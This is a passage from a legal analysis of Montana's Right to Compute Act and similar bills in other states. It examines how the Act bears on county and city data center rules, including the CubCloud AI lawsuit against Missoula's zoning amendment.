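If computing were a right under the Montana constitution, a later legislature could not repeal that right or exempt a law from it. The legislature found that computing already is such a right, but courts decide what the constitution means, so the finding may persuade a judge without being binding. The legislature itself claimed only to be the proper branch to set "policies and principles" on computing, within the context of the constitution.

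The US Supreme Court rejected a more ambitious attempt in *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997). Congress had passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act to restore a strict test that the Court had abandoned in most religious freedom cases. The Court held that Congress may enforce constitutional rights against the states but may not redefine them. That decision does not govern Montana's constitution, but a Montana court would have the same reason to protect its role in interpreting that constitution.

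A challenger would therefore have to win the constitutional argument without much help from the Act, but she would have useful precedent. In *Butte Community Union v. Lewis* (1986), the Montana Supreme Court held that a right is fundamental if it appears in the constitution's Declaration of Rights or if other guaranteed rights would have little meaning without it. Computing arguably meets the second condition, since a person forbidden to use a computer could hardly publish anything or run a business.

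*Wadsworth v. State* (1996) is probably a challenger's best precedent. Wadsworth appraised property for the state's revenue department, which barred him from doing private appraisals in his spare time. Montana's constitution does not mention a right to employment, but it protects the pursuit of "life's basic necessities". The justices reasoned that most people must work to obtain these, so the opportunity to work was a fundamental right too. They applied strict scrutiny and ruled against the department. A challenger could similarly argue that the right to free expression covers the computers people need to exercise it.

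The state would rely on *Montana Cannabis Industry Association v. State* (2012). The legislature had barred medical marijuana providers from charging for their product and limited each to three patients. The providers invoked *Wadsworth*, and a trial judge applied strict scrutiny. The Montana Supreme Court reversed. It held that the right to pursue employment does not include a right to work in a particular industry free of regulation, because the state's police power lets it protect public health, safety and welfare. It also found no fundamental right to use a particular drug, and sent the case back for rational basis review. By the same reasoning, a right to use computers need not include a right to run a bitcoin mine next to a school.

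Montana's property cases also help the state. The department's guidelines list a 1992 ruling that property rights are subject to reasonable regulation under the police power, and a 2005 ruling that owners were not entitled to compensation when voters banned cyanide leaching at mines that had not yet opened. Most of the listed property cases concern compensation, so they do not settle which test applies to a restriction on computing, but they suggest that a court would hesitate to apply strict scrutiny to every rule that limits how owners use their property.

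Supporters of the right to compute could answer that marijuana, unlike computers, was illegal under federal law. They could also argue that the justices deferred to the legislature in the cannabis case, and that the legislature endorsed the right to compute in the Act. But courts that defer to the legislature will defer to the latest one, which may have passed the restriction being challenged.

A court would most likely recognize a constitutional right to use computers for speech but still treat data centers and mining as businesses that the state may regulate. It would hardly need the Act's findings to recognize the speech right.

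Supporters could remove the doubt by amending the constitution. In Montana, two-thirds of the 150 legislators, or 100, can send an amendment to the voters, who can approve it by a simple majority. The Act received 111 votes across the two houses, but some of those legislators might have opposed an amendment because it would have limited the laws they could pass later.

### The model bill and other states

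The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model legislation for states, adopted a version of Montana's Act on August 11, 2025. The R Street Institute article describes the two as essentially identical. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) repeats the core rule word for word and includes no cause of action. It drops the duty to write a risk management policy but keeps such policies on the list of compelling interests. It advises states to place the law beside their statutes on regulatory takings but omits Montana's instruction that the surrounding provisions apply.

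New Hampshire legislators considered a constitutional amendment that, unlike Montana's Act, would have bound later legislatures. The New Hampshire General Court's *Relating to the right to compute* (2025) would have declared that individuals' right to use "computation resources" shall not be infringed, and it needed approval from two-thirds of voters in November 2026. But its next sentence barred only limits that "unreasonably burden" the right, a test that sounds easier for a government to meet than Montana's. A House committee opposed the amendment 17 to 0, and the House killed it by voice vote on January 7, 2026, according to the General Court's record.

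The same lead sponsor, Representative Ammon, also introduced an ordinary bill, the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026). It is clearer than Montana's Act about what counts as an infringement. It forbids governments to restrict computing "or otherwise infringe" on property, expression or privacy, which suggests that a restriction is itself an infringement and that a challenger need not prove one separately. The Reason Foundation told legislators in *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) that the bill would give innovators "an avenue for redress", but the bill has no express cause of action, so they would have had to sue under other law, as in Montana.

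The New Hampshire House passed HB 1124 in March 2026. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), a letter from ALEC's advocacy affiliate, argued in April that the bill would make New Hampshire the second state to recognize the right. According to the New Hampshire General Court's record, the Senate sent the bill to interim study on May 14. In the second year of a New Hampshire term, that usually means the bill is dead.

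Ohio's bill has lasted longer. As introduced, it barred cities, counties and state agencies from restricting lawful computing unless the rule was narrowly tailored and served a compelling interest. That prohibition did not name the legislature. This design reflects a statute's limits better than Montana's does, since a statute can reliably control the governments Ohio's bill named. A House committee approved an amended version on June 10, 2026, the latest step listed in FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025).

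## What has happened when the Act was invoked against data center rules?

The Act made Yellowstone County officials hesitate even before anyone had sued under it. In August 2025, Quantica Infrastructure proposed a data center on about 5,000 acres near the small town of Broadview. Residents objected at county commission meetings to its likely effects on water supplies and energy rates, and more than 7,000 people eventually signed a petition to put data centers to a countywide vote. The commissioners were unsure of their own authority, according to Vanderby (2026), in *How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation*. "We don't know what we have the power to do," the commission's chair, Mark Morse, said in a September 2026 interview.

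The Act forbids no particular data center rule and allows any rule that passes its test, so Vanderby overstates its legal effect in writing that it had effectively tied the commissioners' hands. But a county that expects an expensive lawsuit may choose not to regulate, even if it would have won. Missoula County, which is subject to the same law, had adopted a moratorium two months before Morse's interview.

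### Yellowstone County's lawsuits rest on other law

The Yellowstone petition would require a company to win approval from two-thirds of registered voters before building or expanding a data center (Drew, 2026, *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation*). On July 7, 2026, the county commissioners voted unanimously to ask a court whether the proposal was legal, and the county sued the next day (Molaschi and Olson, 2026, *Yellowstone County asks judge to weigh in on legality of data-center initiative*).

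The county's main argument is about its zoning authority, not computing. The complaint says the data center initiative "exceeds the county's statutory authority", in a passage quoted by the television station KXLF. Steve Williams, a deputy county attorney, relied on *Treasure County v. Edlund*, a recent Montana Supreme Court case about an initiative to regulate wind farms. He called the case "almost directly on point". By his account, the justices held that the wind farm initiative exceeded the zoning authority granted to counties and was unconstitutional. The court's decision in *Cottonwood v. State* (2024) also supports the county's argument. Five of seven justices held that the constitution's limit on local self-government powers also limits the local power of initiative.

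Kassi Solberg, who leads the petition drive, called the commission's decision "Big Government at its most obvious" and said voters should decide how data centers develop in their communities. She objects to the limits on local initiatives, and repealing the Act would not remove those limits.

If the initiative survived the county's suit and passed, a developer could try to use the Act against it. The developer would first have to show that a law adopted by voters counts as a government action, and it is unclear whether it does. If it does, the initiative would be very hard to defend, because voters could reject a project for any reason and the county would struggle to connect a refusal to noise, water or any other harm. The threshold is also very high. If it means two-thirds of registered voters, a project would fail whenever turnout was below two-thirds, even if everyone who voted supported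 it.

In October 2026, the county sued over a second initiative, which would require it to "immediately" disclose communications between its employees and anyone in the data center industry (Tollefson, 2026, *Yellowstone County sues over initiative aimed at Quantica data center*). The Act is irrelevant to that dispute because a duty to disclose communications doesn't restrict anyone's use of a computer.

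### Missoula County's moratorium

Missoula County's commissioners voted unanimously on July 9, 2026 to pause data center construction and expansion for up to a year. The pause covers the whole county except the city of Missoula, according to Fairbanks in *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers*. All 30 public commenters supported it.

The county used interim zoning, a temporary measure that required it to identify an emergency and adopt rules that directly address it. The emergency it cited was the potential impact of data centers, including noise, vibration, heat, air quality, and water and energy use. Karen Hughes, the county's planning director, told the commissioners that energy and water were the main issues. She said backup generation for a 37-megawatt data center would be equivalent to supplying every household in Missoula. The Idaho company Krambu had applied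 in March to put a data center of up to 29 megawatts in an old mill at Bonner, but the mill's owner withdrew his support the week of the vote.

Nobody appears to have challenged the moratorium under the Act, but a challenge could succeed. The county must start a study within 30 working days of adopting interim zoning, according to the TV station KPAX, and Fairbanks says one purpose of the study is to verify that the emergency exists. The Act would require the county to demonstrate that the pause was necessary, and a judge might ask why the county adopted it before verifying the emergency. A challenger could also point to the county's existing rules from 2021, which confine data centers to industrial zones, require a special exemption next to residential areas, and make operators bring new renewable energy onto the grid. Commissioner Josh Slotnick said these rules had kept Krambu from building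 immediately, which suggests that the county could have reviewed applications during the study.

The county's best reply is that it can't easily undo a data center once someone has built it, so a short pause is the mildest way to avoid a permanent mistake. The time limit makes this argument much stronger, since the commissioners can extend the pause only once, for up to another year. John Hart, a lawyer for the county, also told the public that the county has no authority to ban data centers permanently.

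### CubCloud AI v. City of Missoula

The city of Missoula's rule has no end date. In July 2026 city planners told the council that the new zoning code allows data centers only in heavy industrial areas, and that the city has no such areas. Anyone who wanted to build a data center would have to persuade the planning commission and the council to rezone the land.

The code allowed data centers that took up less than half of a facility, according to MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026), a summary from a Montana business news service. CubCloud AI, a company founded in Missoula, complied because its computing equipment filled about 20 percent of its building. *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (Weiss, 2026) reported that city staff called this allowance a "loophole". The council closed it by broadening the definition of a data center.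 The new definition depends on how equipment is used instead of floor area, so CubCloud's small share of the building no longer helps it comply.

The council adopted the amendment in October 2026. MATR calls it a 2025 amendment, which must be a mistake, because the city was still considering the change on September 28, 2026 (Volheim, 2026, *City of Missoula looking to amend zoning code*). Weiss and a later Volheim story (2026, *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula*), both published in November, also date the vote to October.

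CubCloud sued the city on November 4. The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona group that litigates for limited government, represents the company through the Big Sky Legal Project (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The project belongs to the Frontier Institute, which helped draft the Act. The company argues that the city's rules prevent it from expanding, serve no compelling government interest, and are not narrowly tailored. It objects to both the city's definition of a data center and the limits on where one may be located (O'Neil, 2026, *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana*).

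Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute said the city "targets data centers because it considers them the wrong type of business." He argued that an ordinance covering a company like CubCloud is not tailored to noise, light or pollution. City attorney Ryan Sudbury said the city would defend the amendment if the company served it with the lawsuit. The case was still at that early stage in mid-November, with no reported ruling.

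### Does zoning restrict the use of computers?

A court would first have to decide whether the Act covers the ordinance. The Act applies to measures that restrict the "common or intended use" of computational resources, and the city can argue that zoning restricts the use of land. CubCloud may own any server and run any software on it, but it can't put more servers in that building, just as a brewery or a body shop can't open wherever it likes.

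The city can also point to what the legislature left out. The bill's title, in the Montana Legislature's enrolled text, describes a general revision of "laws related to technology" and mentions AI and critical infrastructure but not land use. If lawmakers had meant to apply strict scrutiny to every zoning decision about computing, they would probably have mentioned zoning. Applying it that broadly would also have strange results, because nearly every modern business runs on computers. A rule that kept offices out of a residential street would restrict computing too, and the city would have to prove that the rule was necessary.

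CubCloud's strongest reply is that the Act lists preventing nuisances from data centers' physical infrastructure as a compelling interest. A government needs a compelling interest only for a measure that the Act covers, so the legislature would have had no reason to list this one if rules about the physical side of data centers fell outside the Act. The city could answer that the clause refers to noise limits and similar rules for operating data centers, and that siting is a separate matter. But a limit on fan noise interferes with computing much less than a ban on the building does, so it would be odd if the noise limit had to pass the compelling-interest test and the ban did not.

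The new definition also weakens the city's position. A rule about floor area resembles ordinary zoning, which often regulates the size and layout of buildings. The council's new definition depends on the use of equipment, which ties the restriction more closely to computing itself. A court could use this to avoid the strange consequences the city warns of. It could hold that the Act covers zoning aimed at computing but not general zoning that happens to affect it. The Act's text does not make this distinction, but with it the judge would not have to review every office district in Montana.

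The city could also argue at this stage that the disputed clause about infringing fundamental rights sets a separate condition, and that an ordinary siting rule does not infringe any fundamental right. CubCloud probably has the stronger argument about coverage, but the city is most likely to win on this issue.

### Which harms could justify the ban?

If the Act applies, the city needs a compelling interest. Noise is the easiest harm to fit into the nuisance clause. Hughes told the county commissioners that data centers produce low-frequency noise at all hours. A local cryptocurrency mine at the Bonner Mill Industrial Park caused noise and energy problems from 2017 to 2020, which led the county to write its 2021 rules. The city therefore has evidence of local harm, which the state lacked in the ballot-collection case.

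Bright light shining into a bedroom every night and fumes from backup generators could be nuisances too. Polluted water fits the clause if it reaches other people's land or a public supply. Drew reports that a data center contaminated wastewater in Cheyenne, Wyoming, with a rare bacterium. Heavy water consumption is less obviously a nuisance, because a large customer of a water utility does not usually interfere with anyone's land. The city could still argue that a secure water supply is a compelling interest, even though the Act does not list it, and could cite the state constitution's guarantee of a clean and healthful environment.

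Electricity demand is the hardest harm to classify. Buying a lot of power is not a nuisance in the ordinary sense, even if it raises other people's bills. Preventing blackouts is a much stronger interest than keeping prices down, but the city would need evidence that data centers threaten the supply. According to the Missoula Current, City Council member Daniel Carlino warned that power demand from mining could lead to blackouts, and said the former mine had used as much energy as a third of the homes in Missoula County.

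Most of this evidence concerns facilities much larger than CubCloud's appears to be. A 29-megawatt data center in an old mill may well threaten its neighbors, but the city would have to show that a company using a fifth of one building also threatens its neighbors, or that the city could not write a rule that distinguishes between the two.

### Could a milder rule have worked?

CubCloud's lawyers could propose several alternatives to a ban. The city could cap noise at the property line, require shielded lights, limit power demand, or require cooling systems that use little water. It could also review each project and refuse those that would cause harm. Drew reports that after the contamination in Cheyenne, officials tightened limits on wastewater from large projects, which is milder than banning data centers. Missoula County's 2021 rules show that a neighboring government managed for years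 without a general ban.

Another alternative is the city's previous rule, which allowed small data centers inside larger facilities until October. To justify the change, the city would have to explain what harm these data centers had caused or were likely to cause. Calling the old rule a loophole doesn't explain this, because it means only that the rule allowed something the city wanted to keep out.

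But the city can reasonably answer that floor area is a poor measure of a data center's effects, because modern AI equipment can draw a great deal of power in a small space. A data center that fills a fifth of a large building might use more electricity than everything else in it. Slotnick made a similar point when he said that a data center "meant something very different" in 2021. A definition based on equipment may therefore match the actual harms better than the old one did, and a court that requires narrow tailoring should prefer rules that do so.

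The city can also defend choosing a location rule over limits on noise or power. The Act lets governments "prevent" nuisances as well as abate them, and separating noisy businesses from homes is one of the oldest reasons for zoning. The US Supreme Court upheld zoning a century ago partly because a nuisance may be "a right thing in the wrong place". A noise limit works only if the city measures the noise, proves a violation and makes the company fix it, and neighbors lose sleep in the meantime. By then the company may have spent millions of dollars on the building and will fight any order to close it.

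This argument supports keeping data centers away from homes better than it supports keeping them out of the whole city. Missoula has no land where the code allows a data center. Owners may ask for rezoning, so the city could argue that the ban is not absolute, but the council can refuse. According to MATR, council member Kristen Jordan is also preparing a proposal for a two-year moratorium on data centers in heavy industrial zones. If the council adopted it, even a successful rezoning would not help until the moratorium ended.

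The city might also argue that CubCloud could expand just outside city limits, but that argument weakened in July, when the county paused new data centers there too. If the county's pause covers facilities like CubCloud's, the company can't expand anywhere in Missoula County for now.

If the Act covers the ordinance, the city will probably lose, at least in CubCloud's case. A judge could rule only that the city may not apply the ban to a small facility with no record of complaints. The city could then keep its restriction on large data centers, or rewrite the definition with a threshold for power or noise. A threshold would be easier to defend because the city could base it on evidence about when data centers start to cause trouble.

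### How the 2023 mining law differs

Two years earlier, the legislature passed a very different kind of law for digital asset mining. Section 76-2-1003 of the Montana Code Annotated, part of the planning and zoning statutes, lists the local rules it forbids. A city or county may not impose requirements on a mining business that it does not also impose on data centers. It may not keep mining businesses out of industrial zones. It also may not stop people from mining at home, except through existing noise ordinances. A mining business operating by May 2, 2023, may continue regardless of later zoning changes.

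A judge can apply most of these rules without weighing anything. A city that bars a mine from an industrial zone breaks the law, no matter how loud the mine is. The Act protects far more kinds of computing, but nobody can be sure what it forbids until a court examines the government's reasons and evidence. Morse complained about this uncertainty in Yellowstone County. It can also hurt companies. CubCloud, for example, has to win an argument about tailoring to get what a mining business could get by citing a sentence in the code.

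Because of this difference, if Missoula has any area zoned for industry, a bitcoin mine may operate there but an AI company with similar machines may not. Jordan's proposed moratorium in heavy industrial zones could not lawfully keep out mines either. CubCloud could argue that a ban on data centers does little for the neighbors if an equally loud mine can move in. The city could fairly reply that the legislature made that exception and left it no choice.

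Each side can also use the mining law to interpret the Act. The city can argue that the law shows the legislature knows how to restrict zoning when it wants to. CubCloud can reply that lawmakers had already seen cities use zoning against computing, so they would have expected a broad ban on restrictive ordinances to cover zoning. The exception for noise ordinances helps the company a little, because it suggests that the legislature considered noise limits a reasonable way to deal with noisy computers, at least in homes.

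### What the 2027 legislature could change

The legislature meets in early 2027 and could settle the zoning question in either direction with one sentence. Slotnick expects AI companies to lobby legislators, and he told the moratorium hearing that the legislature has "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done". An amendment could do that by listing the data center rules it forbids, as the mining law does for mines.

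*Press Pause on Data Centers*, from the advocacy group Northern Plains, calls for a two-year statewide pause while Montana writes rules for the industry, and objects that the state has weakened local control. The legislature could enact such a pause without repealing the Act, most safely by stating that the Act does not apply to the pause. The draft bill on data centers' power costs, which Zolnikov's committee advanced in September 2026, is much narrower. It would leave cities and counties unsure whether they can decide where data centers go.
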